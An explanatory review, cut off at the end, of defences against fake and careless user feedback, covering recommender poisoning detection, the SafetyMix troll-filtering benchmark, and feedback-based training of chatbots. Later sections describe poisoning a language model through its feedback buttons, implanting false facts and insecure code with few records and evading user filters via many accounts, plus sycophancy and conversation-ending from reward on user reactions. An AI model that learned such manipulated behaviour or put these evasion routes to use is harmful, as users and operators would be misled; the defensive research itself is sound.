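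Lai and colleagues tested PDR on YelpCHI, a set of 67,395 ratings of Chicago restaurants and hotels, and on 232,082 Amazon ratings of films and television programmes. To promote five randomly chosen items, they added fake users equal in number to between 0.3% and 2% of the existing users, each with up to 15 ratings. They gave PDR the correct label for 30% of the fake users. At the 2% level on Yelp, roughly 530 of the about 760 fake users therefore had a "normal" label.

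The outcome measure was the hit ratio, the share of users whose top-ten recommendations include a promoted item, averaged over the five items. The table gives the results for the strongest of the six attacks compared, at the 2% level. Like the system that the 2016 imitation attack targeted, the recommender in these tests used matrix factorisation, which represents each user and item as a short list of numbers. The fixed-label defence adds a similar detector but, like GraphRfi, trains it on labels that don't change.

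| Condition | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.214 | 0.183 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.880 | 0.923 |
| Attack, detector with fixed labels | 0.401 | 0.624 |
| Attack, PDR | 0.364 | 0.557 |

On Yelp, the attack raised the hit ratio by 0.666. The fixed-label detector removed 72% of that increase, and PDR removed 77%. On Amazon, they removed 40% and 49%. Most of the protection came from giving suspected users less weight, which GraphRfi already did. PDR's treatment of uncertain labels added a smaller amount. Even with PDR, the promoted items appeared in far more recommendation lists than before the attack.

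PDR did better than the fixed-label detector in all 20 comparisons, with a lower hit ratio for each combination of two datasets, two attacks and five attack sizes. The largest gap came from a weaker attack on Amazon at the 2% level, where the hit ratio was 0.407 with no defence, 0.382 with fixed labels and 0.220 with PDR. At the 0.3% level of the same attack, the fixed-label detector raised the hit ratio from 0.201 with no defence to 0.274. These figures are averages of five runs, with no indication of how much the runs varied.

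In the tests on GraphRfi, Lai and colleagues also tried deleting the injected users they had identified. This sometimes worked worse than leaving them in, which they attribute to the detector losing examples of fake users. An operator who bans every known attacker may therefore want to keep the banned accounts' records for training the detector.

PDR's results should be read with caution because the hit ratio does not measure detection accuracy. A defence could lower it by reducing the weight of many honest users along with the fakes. Plots of the average suspicion during training show that PDR, unlike GraphRfi, kept treating mislabelled fakes as suspicious, but Lai and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate or how many honest users lost influence. They also report no prediction error, although they set aside 20% of the normal ratings for testing.

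They also seem not to have measured how PDR affects recommendation accuracy when there is no attack. Their tables give the same clean hit ratio for all three systems, 0.214 on Yelp and 0.183 on Amazon. A recommender that gives little weight to thousands of users with "fake" labels should produce at least slightly different recommendations, so these entries are probably one baseline's results copied across the row.

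The clean figure for Amazon is also odd because it is so high. The dataset has 71,187 items, so an average item should appear in about 0.014% of top-ten lists, not 18.3%. One of the five promoted items may already have been in nearly everyone's list while the other four were in almost nobody's, which would give an average close to 0.2. In that case, the difference between 0.624 and 0.557 could come from one item's ranking changing.

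It is also unclear which part of PDR accounts for its gains over the fixed-label detector. PDR has soft priors, a different loss and a rule for updating the priors, and no experiment separates their effects. Lai and colleagues found that changing the AUROC at which the updates begin made little difference, and that knowing a larger share of the injected users in advance helped. Running PDR with α set to zero would have shown what the updates contribute. Under the intended schedule, the updates can raise a "normal" user's prior to only about 0.41, so most of the gain may come from the loss.

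Finally, the attacker knew the recommender and its data in full, a demanding assumption. But Lai and colleagues describe versions of the attack only for the plain recommender and GraphRfi. An attacker who knew about PDR could try to keep the fake users' posteriors below 0.4 during the early updates.

### What "fake" means in the data

Besides the injected users, both datasets contain thousands of existing users labelled "fake", though nobody confirmed that they were attackers. The detector learns what a fake user looks like from these existing users.

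The Yelp labels come from the site's own filter, which sorts reviews into "recommended" and "not recommended". Stony Brook University, which distributes YelpCHI, treats the filtered reviews as fake and calls the labels "near" ground truth. It counts a user as a spammer if the filter rejected even one of their reviews. This rule labels 20.3% of users as spammers, although 13.2% of reviews are labelled fake.

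Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues first collected this data for *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013). The labels came from Yelp's filter, which was a trade secret and, as Yelp admitted, produced some false positives. A classifier trained on the wording of restaurant reviews matched the filter's labels 67.8% of the time on a balanced sample. Adding information about reviewers' behaviour, such as how many reviews they posted in a day and how far their ratings departed from other people's, raised this to 86.1%. The researchers argued that genuine reviewers were unlikely to behave in these unusual ways, so most of the labels were probably right.

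The argument is weaker than it seems, because Mukherjee and colleagues also suspected that Yelp's filter relied on behaviour. If it did, a classifier that used behaviour would agree with the filter whether or not the filter was correct. An honest customer who writes short reviews and disagrees with the majority also looks more like a spammer on two of their measures.

Later evidence suggests that many of the "fake" labels were wrong, at least by Yelp's own judgement. In *Reviews in Motion*, Amos, Maio and colleagues (2022) rechecked the dataset's 201 businesses in 2020. Of the reviews that Yelp had not recommended when the data was collected in 2012 and that were still on the site, 41.3% were now recommended. Only 3.9% of the reviews it had recommended were now not recommended. They warn against using Yelp's categories as ground truth.

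PDR's priors allow for a 1% error rate among "fake" labels, where Yelp reversed 41% of its decisions, and a 20% error rate among "normal" labels, where Yelp reversed 4%. The comparison is rough, because Yelp classifies reviews while PDR classifies users, and Yelp's later decisions may also be wrong. Part of the 20% has to cover injected fake users labelled "normal", but even in the largest attack they were less than 2% of the Yelp users with that label. An honest reviewer whom the filter caught by mistake therefore starts with a 0.99 prior probability of being fake, and PDR would start to clear them only if the posterior were below 0.4.

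Yelp may label a review "not recommended" without thinking it is fake. Yelp says its software considers quality, reliability and user activity. The software did not recommend 17% of the roughly 22 million reviews contributed in 2025. That year, Yelp also improved the software's ability to filter out reviews with too little detail. Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, found that reviews by less-established users were disproportionately likely to be labelled "not recommended". A detector trained on these labels may therefore learn to rate newcomers as more suspicious.

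The Amazon labels are weaker evidence of intent. Lai and colleagues used reviews with more than 20 helpfulness votes from other customers. They labelled a review normal if more than 70% of its votes were "helpful" and fake otherwise, then labelled any user with a fake review as a fake user. Under this rule, a user whose review was rated helpful by 14 of 21 voters is fake. The rule labelled 19,909 of the 39,578 users as fake, about half the dataset. Honest reviewers can easily attract unhelpful votes by writing badly or criticising a popular film.

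Zhang and colleagues had used a more careful rule on similar Amazon data. They pooled all the votes on a user's reviews, required at least 20, and labelled the user genuine if more than 70% were helpful and fake if fewer than 30% were. They left out everyone in between, whereas the rule in the PDR tests counts reviews in that range as fake. But their detector's inputs included the ratio of helpful to unhelpful votes, which nearly defines the label. GraphRfi's high detection scores on Amazon are therefore weak evidence that it can recognise attackers. Lai and colleagues followed the same list of user features for their network.

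### Fakes copied from real users

Independent tests of PDR are hard to find, even though its journal version appeared in 2023. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) still gives GraphRfi as an example of a defence that detects fake users. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tests a new attack against three defences, including one that finds and removes fake users, but not against PDR.

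The most relevant recent study is of a different Bayesian detector. In *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) trained the LightGCN recommender on film ratings from MovieLens, then tried to identify fake users from its numerical summaries of each user. The AUROC was between 0.936 and 1 for fakes with artificially generated profiles, but fell to chance level, between 0.48 and 0.51, for fakes that copied a real user's items and ratings apart from one to three promoted items.

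They also prove that if a recommender's summary of a user leaves out everything that distinguishes fakes from real people, no detector that sees only the summary can beat chance. LightGCN's summaries depend on which items a user rated and ignore the scores. PDR's network does use the scores, so the result does not apply to it directly, but the copied profiles include real scores too. Nobody appears to have tested PDR against such profiles.

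Swarup and colleagues found the copies with a much simpler check, which measured the largest overlap between each user's list of items and any other user's. It had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 but an average precision of only 0.50 to 0.57, so an operator working down the list of suspects would encounter roughly as many honest users as fake ones.

Their results on confidence bear more directly on PDR's update rule. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a detector gives and how often it is right. The error was 0.006 for the easiest attack and 0.374 for the hardest, the copied profiles, where the detector was often confident and wrong. PDR changes a prior when the posterior looks confident, so if its network has the same fault, the updates would reinforce its mistakes on the attacks that are hardest to detect.

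The problem's severity varied by dataset. On two others, Amazon musical instruments and the DVD-review site CiaoDVD, the AUROC for copied profiles was about 0.81 and 0.85. The detector also depended heavily on labelled examples. In one CiaoDVD test of a simpler attack, it scored between 0.83 and 0.87 with them and about 0.61 without them.

### Suspicion over time

PDR is "adaptive" in that it updates its estimates with each pass through a fixed set of ratings. Lai and colleagues chose their test ratings at random rather than from a later period, so the experiments do not show how PDR would respond if honest users' tastes changed over several months.

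GraphRfi's detector, the basic design for one version of PDR, uses prediction error as a sign of fraud, so it may mistake a change in taste for an attack. Suppose the recommender is usually off by half a star when it predicts a user's ratings, a squared error of 0.25. If the user's taste changes and the predictions are now off by two stars, the squared error is 4, or 16 times as large. The detector may then reduce the weight of that user's ratings, which the recommender needs to learn the new taste. The predictions would stay wrong, and the user would continue to look suspicious.

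*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tests detection under drift on a network of 45,954 Yelp reviews. In a separate attack test, its method, which learns without fraud labels, had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on three other networks but only 0.74 to 0.79 on Yelp for three of the four attacks, so that drop reflects the Yelp data and not the drift. In the drift test, three detectors trained on Yelp's labels overtook it on a score that combined detection with stability, reaching 0.49 to 0.72 against its 0.41. But those labels treat filtered reviews as fraud, so detectors can score well by reproducing decisions that Yelp may later reverse.

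## Careless and hostile users of a chatbot: the SafetyMix experiments

PDR's datasets contained thousands of "fake" users whose intentions nobody had confirmed. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta AI avoided this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) by starting with correctly labelled messages and then corrupting some of the labels. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, runs the same tests on simulated careless and hostile users.

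The SafetyMix experiments consider a chatbot that learns from its users which messages are offensive. Each user supplies messages and labels them "safe" or "unsafe", and a classifier trains on these labelled messages. Ju and colleagues call users who label correctly "helpers" and everyone else "trolls", including people who are merely careless.

### Seven kinds of user

Each type of user has a transition matrix, which gives the probability that they will apply each label to a message that is really safe and to one that is really unsafe. A helper's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the matrix for a user who flips every label has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Two error rates determine the whole matrix, because the probabilities for each kind of message add up to 1.

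| User type | Messages supplied | Safe messages labelled "unsafe" | Unsafe messages labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Standard troll | Ordinary | 80% | 80% |
| Master troll | Difficult | 80% | 80% |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 40% | 40% |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult | 0% | 100% |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult | 100% | 0% |
| Gaslight troll | Difficult, all unsafe | (supplies none) | 100% |

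Crowdworkers wrote the difficult messages to be hard to classify, for example by insulting someone without swearing. The lazy troll labels 80% of its messages at random and gets half of those right by chance, so 40% of all its labels are wrong.

The names suggest motives, but the simulated users are defined only by their error rates and choice of messages. A safe troll could be a vandal or a bored person who presses the same button every time. The filters that Ju and colleagues tested only select records to remove, whatever the reason for the wrong label.

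### Filtering records and filtering users

Each experiment used 200 training messages from about 20 users. Half the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single type. The filters had no trusted sample. Ju and colleagues measured the damage by testing the finished classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled ordinary messages, 100 of them unsafe. They gave the safe and unsafe classes equal weight, so guessing would produce an error rate of 50%.

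The record filter, called per-example removal, splits the training data into several parts. For each part, it trains a classifier on the other parts and uses it to predict the labels in that part. It then deletes every record whose label disagrees with the prediction and trains a final classifier on the remaining records.

The user filter makes the same predictions but counts disagreements for each user. If a user's share of disagreements exceeds a threshold, it deletes everything from that user. The combined filter removes the worst users entirely, then removes disputed records from the others. This second step lets it use a more lenient threshold for removing users.

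The fourth method, Soft PURR (for "per-user robust removal"), gives each record a score:

score = α × record's own trust + (1 − α) × average trust of the same user's other records.

A record's trust is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose. Its score is a weighted average of its own trust and the average trust of the user's other records. The operator sets the weighting with α, which is between 0 and 1, and removes records that score below a threshold. Suppose that α is 0.5, so both parts count equally, that the threshold is also 0.5, and that a record's own trust is 0.6. If the user's other records average 0.2, the score is 0.4 and the record is removed. If they average 0.9, the score is 0.75 and the record is kept, although the classifier found the label equally plausible in both cases.

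A bad record can also be kept if its user has a good history. If a record's own trust is 0.1 and the user's other records average 0.95, the score is 0.525, just enough to keep it. Unlike a Bayesian calculation, the formula doesn't account for the length of the history, so three earlier records count as much as three hundred.

Ju and colleagues remark that setting α to 0 turns this method into the record filter. That conflicts with their formula, in which α = 0 ignores the record's own trust and α = 1 gives the record filter. The remark fits a different version in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the report on Meta's chatbot, where the score is the record's own trust plus α times the *sum* of the trust in the user's other records. A sum would favour prolific users, since someone with 50 other records would score higher than someone with five with the same average trust.

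### What the filters achieved

The table gives the final classifier's error rate. Perfect removal uses the researchers' knowledge of which records were bad.

| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Record filter | User filter | Combined filter | Soft PURR | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all honest) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
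| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Standard trolls did the most damage. Half the users flipped 80% of their labels, so 40% of all labels were wrong, and the classifier's error rate rose from 4% to 31%. The record filter cut the error rate to 19% and the combined filter cut it to 12%. Even perfect removal left it at 8%, because the classifier then had less data to learn from.

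Lazy trolls raised the error rate to 16%. The record filter and the combined filter both reduced it to 8%, close to the 6% for perfect removal, so knowing which user supplied each record made no difference. That knowledge did help against safe and unsafe trolls, who gave every message the same label. The record filter barely reduced the error rate from these trolls, while the combined filter roughly halved it.

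Ju and colleagues conclude that methods that consider the user work best. This is true of the combined filter, but the plain user filter never beat the record filter. They explain that deleting everything a troll contributed is too severe because it also deletes the troll's correct labels.

They also report precision, the share of removed records that were bad, and recall, the share of bad records that the filter removed. Each cell gives precision first, then recall.

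| Troll type | Record filter | User filter | Combined filter | Soft PURR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% / 68% | 67% / 69% | 54% / 83% | 52% / 95% |
| Master | 55% / 63% | 68% / 64% | 55% / 79% | 55% / 84% |
| Safe | 52% / 49% | 48% / 95% | 40% / 96% | 23% / 6% |
| Unsafe | 59% / 56% | 52% / 95% | 44% / 97% | 56% / 27% |
| Lazy | 56% / 91% | 53% / 59% | 46% / 86% | 39% / 96% |
| Gaslight | 29% / 12% | 100% / 63% | 68% / 63% | 22% / 7% |

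These figures do not fit the explanation about severity. Against standard trolls, the user filter had higher precision than the record filter and about the same recall, so it should have left cleaner data, yet its final error rate was higher. The two tables may describe different runs, because the error rates are averages over ten runs (five for Soft PURR), while the precision and recall figures appear to come from the best-performing models.

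The low precision means that many honest records were lost. With standard trolls, 80 of the 200 labels were wrong. At 83% recall and 54% precision, the combined filter removed about 66 of them, along with about 57 correctly labelled records. At most 20 of those 57 can have come from trolls, so at least 37 of the helpers' 100 records were wrongly removed. The classifier still improved greatly, because wrong labels fell from 40% of the data to about 18%. An operator who only wants a better classifier may accept this loss, but precision this low would be a poor basis for banning people.

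When every user was honest, filtering did little harm. The combined filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%, the user filter raised it to 6%, and Soft PURR left it unchanged. One percentage point on this measure is equivalent to missing two more of the 100 unsafe test messages. Ju and colleagues do not say how many honest records the filters removed in this case.

### Why gaslight trolls defeated the filters

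A gaslight troll supplies only difficult unsafe messages and labels them all "safe". Without a filter, the error rate was 21%. The combined filter raised it to 28% and the user filter to 38%. None of the methods improved on ordinary training.

All the filters measure trust by comparing a label with the prediction of a classifier trained on the same users' labels. Gaslight trolls supplied half the training data, which contained no correctly labelled difficult messages. A classifier trained on this data learns to label such messages safe, so the trolls' labels match its predictions and get high trust scores. The record filter removed about 12 of the trolls' 100 records and about 29 of the helpers' 100. Averaging trust over each user's history doesn't correct this, because the trolls' other records also match the classifier's predictions.

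The user filter's classifier had the highest error rate in the table, which is harder to explain. With 100% precision and 63% recall, the filter should have removed 63 bad records and no good ones. Here too, the figures may come from different runs.

The 21% error rate may also understate the harm. Gaslight trolls mislabel difficult messages, but the test used only ordinary ones, and Ju and colleagues did not measure how many difficult unsafe messages the classifier learned to accept. They consider gaslight trolls realistic. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a similar case from real chat logs, in which a user praised a model for harmful replies.

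### Tests on BlenderBot 3 users

Ju and colleagues also tried the approach on real conversations between BlenderBot 3 and the public. Three crowdworkers judged each of 527 user messages from 81 conversations, and the majority vote decided the label. An existing safety classifier then scored the messages. The researchers compared filtering on each message's score alone with Soft PURR, which also used the average score of the user's other messages. Soft PURR had better precision and recall for several values of α.

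This is encouraging, but the task differed from the one in SafetyMix. These users had not labelled anything, so the aim was to find bad messages rather than wrong labels. The crowdworkers were asked only whether each message was a good response. They rated 31% of the human messages in the deployment data as poor, and fewer than half of those (42%) as rude or inappropriate. Many of the "troll" messages were therefore off-topic or nonsensical, which could come from hostility, boredom or misunderstanding.

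The BlenderBot 3 report announced that Meta would filter by user when training later versions. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, then applied the user filter to 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from the public. They trained a classifier to predict whether people would consider a reply good, and tested it on replies that three crowdworkers had rated the same way. Filtering raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training instead on 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers who had instructions, about a quarter as many, helped much more, giving 88.8%. Combining these labels with the filtered reactions gave 89.2%.

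The users' histories were probably too short for the filter to have much effect. Only 19% of conversations contained any reaction, which works out to two or three reactions in each of those conversations. SafetyMix had about ten labels per user.

Xu and colleagues also found that people who behave badly in conversation may still give honest feedback. They classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety check flagged more than 5% of its messages. In these conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users gave a thumbs up, compared with 76.6% of those that got no reaction. In ordinary conversations the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. A thumbs up from an abusive user was less reliable but still informative, so a filter that discarded all feedback from such users would lose many honest labels.

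None of these tests retrained a model repeatedly, so Ju and colleagues leave open whether errors would build up over successive rounds or correct themselves. Their experiments also kept each user's type fixed, so the results do not show what happens when an honest user's judgement changes or a hostile user behaves well at first.

### Later work on trust in individual users

SafetyMix comes from an earlier period of chatbot research. Its classifier had 128 million parameters, and an operator today could ask a general-purpose language model whether a message is offensive instead of training a small classifier on 200 labels. But operators must still decide whom to trust when they collect votes and preferences about language models' answers.

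User-level filtering requires the operator to know which records come from the same person. The SafetyMix data included this information, but on an open website one person can use several identities, and an identity with a single record has no history. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a test used on a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. The test compares the votes from each IP address with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, and flags addresses whose votes are too unusual. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, warn that a determined attacker can evade such a test by changing addresses.

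Zhao and colleagues also show why a single careless vote on an open-ended question is hard to distinguish from an honest difference of opinion. They asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to such questions, with clear criteria and unlimited time. The students' agreement ranged from −12 to 27, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. The researchers suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people tend to agree more about which model is better overall than about individual answers.

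Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, turned a similar idea into a Bayesian method. They propose showing users answers from two models, one stronger than the other. The method assumes that

chance of choosing the stronger model's answer = 0.5 + attentiveness × (μ − 0.5),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose it. Attentiveness runs from 0, for someone who chooses at random, to 1. From each user's past choices, the method calculates a posterior distribution for that person's attentiveness, and the operator then discards the least attentive users.

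The length of a user's history also matters. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user is expected to choose the stronger model in 37 of 50 choices, and a user choosing at random in 25, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With ten choices, the expected numbers are about seven and five, so the two kinds of user are easy to confuse. Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each. With μ at 0.74, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its original version from 60% to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering made no difference.

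This method is meant to detect careless users, not hostile ones. Attentiveness cannot be negative, so someone who deliberately chose the worse answer every time would appear to be choosing at random. The operator would still remove that user, but would mistake the hostility for carelessness. The version Cai and Li tested also assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so an honest user whose questions both models answer equally well would look careless.

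*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from several simulated experts who compare the behaviour of simulated robots. The system gives each expert a trust value between −1 and 1, ignoring experts with values near zero and reversing the answers of those with negative values. Reversing answers can recover information that a filter would discard. In SafetyMix, for example, reversing all of a standard troll's labels would have made 80% of them correct.

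With three reliable experts and one who favoured the wrong option, the system identified the hostile expert in all 200 runs and gave it an average trust of about −0.84. When the hostile expert reversed its preferences only a quarter or half of the time, the system's trust in it was near zero or slightly positive. At one half, its answers were unrelated to the truth, so its record was the same as a careless expert's. The method also needs reliable experts to outnumber hostile ones. With one reliable expert and three hostile ones, it trusted the hostile experts in every run.

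People sometimes infer a motive from a low score anyway. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project in which paid workers labelled Reddit posts. The researchers flagged workers as "malicious" if they agreed with the majority of the other annotators less than 25% of the time. Their inspection had found people labelling without reading, apparently to get through more work. Removing those labels was reasonable, but the evidence suggested haste rather than a wish to corrupt the data. A low score may not even mean carelessness. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues found that most annotators with extremely low reliability scores had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate.

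Removing inconsistent people can also change the majority judgment in the remaining data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators who judged harm more consistently tended to rate content as more harmful. Filtering out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Even attentive, honest users change their standards over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Among voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month for the same voter. A filter built on the assumption that users' standards stay constant would gradually rate its long-standing users as less trustworthy. Votes on which model was better were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's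 share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Trust estimates based on those choices, like Cai and Li's, should therefore be less affected by this drift than estimates based on whether a user calls an answer good or bad.

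## Ratings and preferences given to language models

Developers train chatbots on users' ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs up, and on their choices between two answers to the same question. Developers usually use this feedback to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then adjust the chatbot to write answers that score higher.

For choices between two answers, the standard loss is

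loss = −log(probability that the chosen answer is better),

where the probability depends on the difference between the two scores. If one answer scores two points more than the other, the probability that it is better is 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the user chose that answer and 2.13 if they chose the other. Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, so a careless click and a hostile one have the same effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and applies a similar loss to the chatbot itself.

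Single ratings need a different method. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. Meta combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on real users. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. But users often give hearts to friendly farewells, and the chatbot with the larger weight began ending conversations needlessly. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.7%.

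Honest feedback can do more serious damage. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which probably contributed to the problem. The account mentions no attacker, so a harmful change after training on feedback is not in itself evidence of poisoning.

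### Who responds

People rate very few answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Meta's users gave a heart to about 0.1% of its chatbot's messages.

The people who respond also differ from those who don't. Nam and colleagues used software to classify the tone of the developers' messages, and found that about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

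Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users respond, the operator receives 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of the answers were good and every user rated honestly.

### Estimating quality from skewed ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose a Bayesian correction for this bias. For each topic, it estimates the share of answers that are good (q) and two conditional response rates, one for satisfied users (r) and one for dissatisfied users. The ratio of the second rate to the first is κ (kappa), which is 5 in the example. The expected counts are

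thumbs up per answer = q × r

thumbs down per answer = (1 − q) × κ × r.

The operator observes two numbers but has three unknowns, so many combinations of the unknowns fit the data equally well. The same 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down could come from a chatbot with only 44% good answers if satisfied and dissatisfied users both responded at a rate of 3.6%. More ratings of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

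Cai and Li faced the same difficulty in estimating users' attentiveness. Someone who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when that model is better 60% of the time, or only 20% attentive when it is always better. They suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to find out how often the stronger model is really better.

Morandi and Viswanathan instead use priors on how users respond. Their default priors centre r on 7% and κ on 2.5, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 for r and 1.8 for κ. They do not put an informative prior on quality. The model is hierarchical, so estimates for topics with few ratings also draw on data from the other topics. To estimate overall quality, the model weights each topic by its share of all conversations, not its share of ratings.

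An operator can set the centres of these priors from the rates on a dashboard. Suppose 5% of answers receive a thumbs up and 10% a thumbs down. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest temporarily assuming that half the answers are good, which gives r = 10% and κ = 2.

They argue that this is not circular because the priors are wide enough to cover any plausible quality between 30% and 70%. But the shortcut still assumes a quality of 50%. By their calculation, that range of quality implies a κ from 0.9 to 4.7, while one standard deviation either side of 2 covers only 1.1 to 3.6. In the earlier example, where 80% of answers are good, the shortcut gives a κ of 1.25 instead of the true 5.

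The deployment in their opening example is even further from the shortcut's assumption, with 34% of ratings positive but an estimated true quality of 83%. If the deployment is treated as a single topic, these figures require a κ of about 9.5, more than two standard deviations above the default prior's centre.

### How well the correction worked

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They counted answers that scored at least 7 as good, which was 62.5% of them. They discarded about half the data because it didn't fit clearly into a topic, which left 10,232 answers in 18 topics. They then simulated users who always rated honestly but differed in how often they responded.

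In the main test, κ varied between topics from 1 to 10. The raw average gave a quality estimate of 26%, and the correction with operator-set priors gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Across 50 repetitions with new simulated response rates, the interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 percentage points wide, and the central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50.

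A small trusted sample could do better. If people checked 200 random answers, the 95% interval would be only about 13 points wide, provided the checkers could agree on which answers were good.

The table shows the error in percentage points as the largest possible κ changes.

| Largest κ | Raw average | Adjusted for topic only | Weak priors on response rates | Operator-set priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
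| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often (κ = 1), the operator-set priors made the estimate much worse than the raw average because they corrected for a bias that wasn't there. With κ up to 30, the priors still helped a great deal, but the error grew again.

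The simulated data also suited the priors. Satisfied users' response rates averaged 7%, exactly the centre of the default prior, and the typical κ in the main test was about 3.2, close to 2.5. Users rated 16.7% of answers in that test, compared with between 0.5% and 5% in the real deployments that Morandi and Viswanathan cite. Morandi and Viswanathan advise operators to try different priors on a small checked sample and to distrust an estimate that changes greatly with the prior.

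### Outdated priors and dishonest ratings

Priors can also go out of date. Suppose the operator in the earlier example has correctly set κ to 5. The next 1,000 answers receive 16 thumbs up, as before, but 40 thumbs down instead of 20. If the operator keeps κ at 5, the estimated quality falls from 80% to 67%.

Three different explanations would produce the same counts. Quality may really have fallen to 67%, with everyone slightly more likely to respond. It may still be 80%, but a more prominent feedback button has doubled the response rate among dissatisfied users. Or fake users may have added 20 thumbs down.

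Morandi and Viswanathan recommend setting the priors once and changing them only if the feedback buttons change. This seems risky, because users' standards can change even if the buttons don't, as happened among long-standing Chatbot Arena voters. Their system includes alarms for changes in the mix of topics, for new topics and for changes in a topic's ratings. But they tested none of these alarms, and the ratings alarm could go off under any of the three explanations above.

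Morandi and Viswanathan state that the model assumes honest feedback, and they leave coordinated manipulation to future work. Its posterior therefore describes the chatbot's quality, not the chance that a particular user is lying.

### A small number of hostile votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether one ordinary user could change a chatbot through its feedback buttons. The simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the model's answers, but not edit the answers or the training data. Most of the experiments used an open model with 7 billion parameters.

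In one test, poisoning 200 of the 2,000 training records raised the model's rate of choosing a false statement about an invented animal over a true one from 5% to as much as 65%. In another, with false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It was still 73% when 100 poisoned records were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, a share of about 1%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, so adding a large amount of honest feedback may not weaken an attack.

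The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In the tests with invented facts and false news, it generally gave its original answers unless the amount of poison was very large. With 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, it gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers after training with 200 poisoned records. When the model was trained with DPO, the effect on the invented facts was only 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers.

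Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an operator watching only such scores would probably have missed the attack. Honest errors could also hide the poisoned votes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

Hillel and colleagues did not test a detector, but a detector might start by looking for accounts with unusually many votes on one subject. In the Google figures, developers gave about one rating for every two people over nine weeks, so a single account with 100 votes on one subject would stand out. An attacker could avoid this by using 100 accounts that vote once each, which would leave user filters like those in SafetyMix with no voting histories to assess.

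### Random and targeted corruption at the same rate

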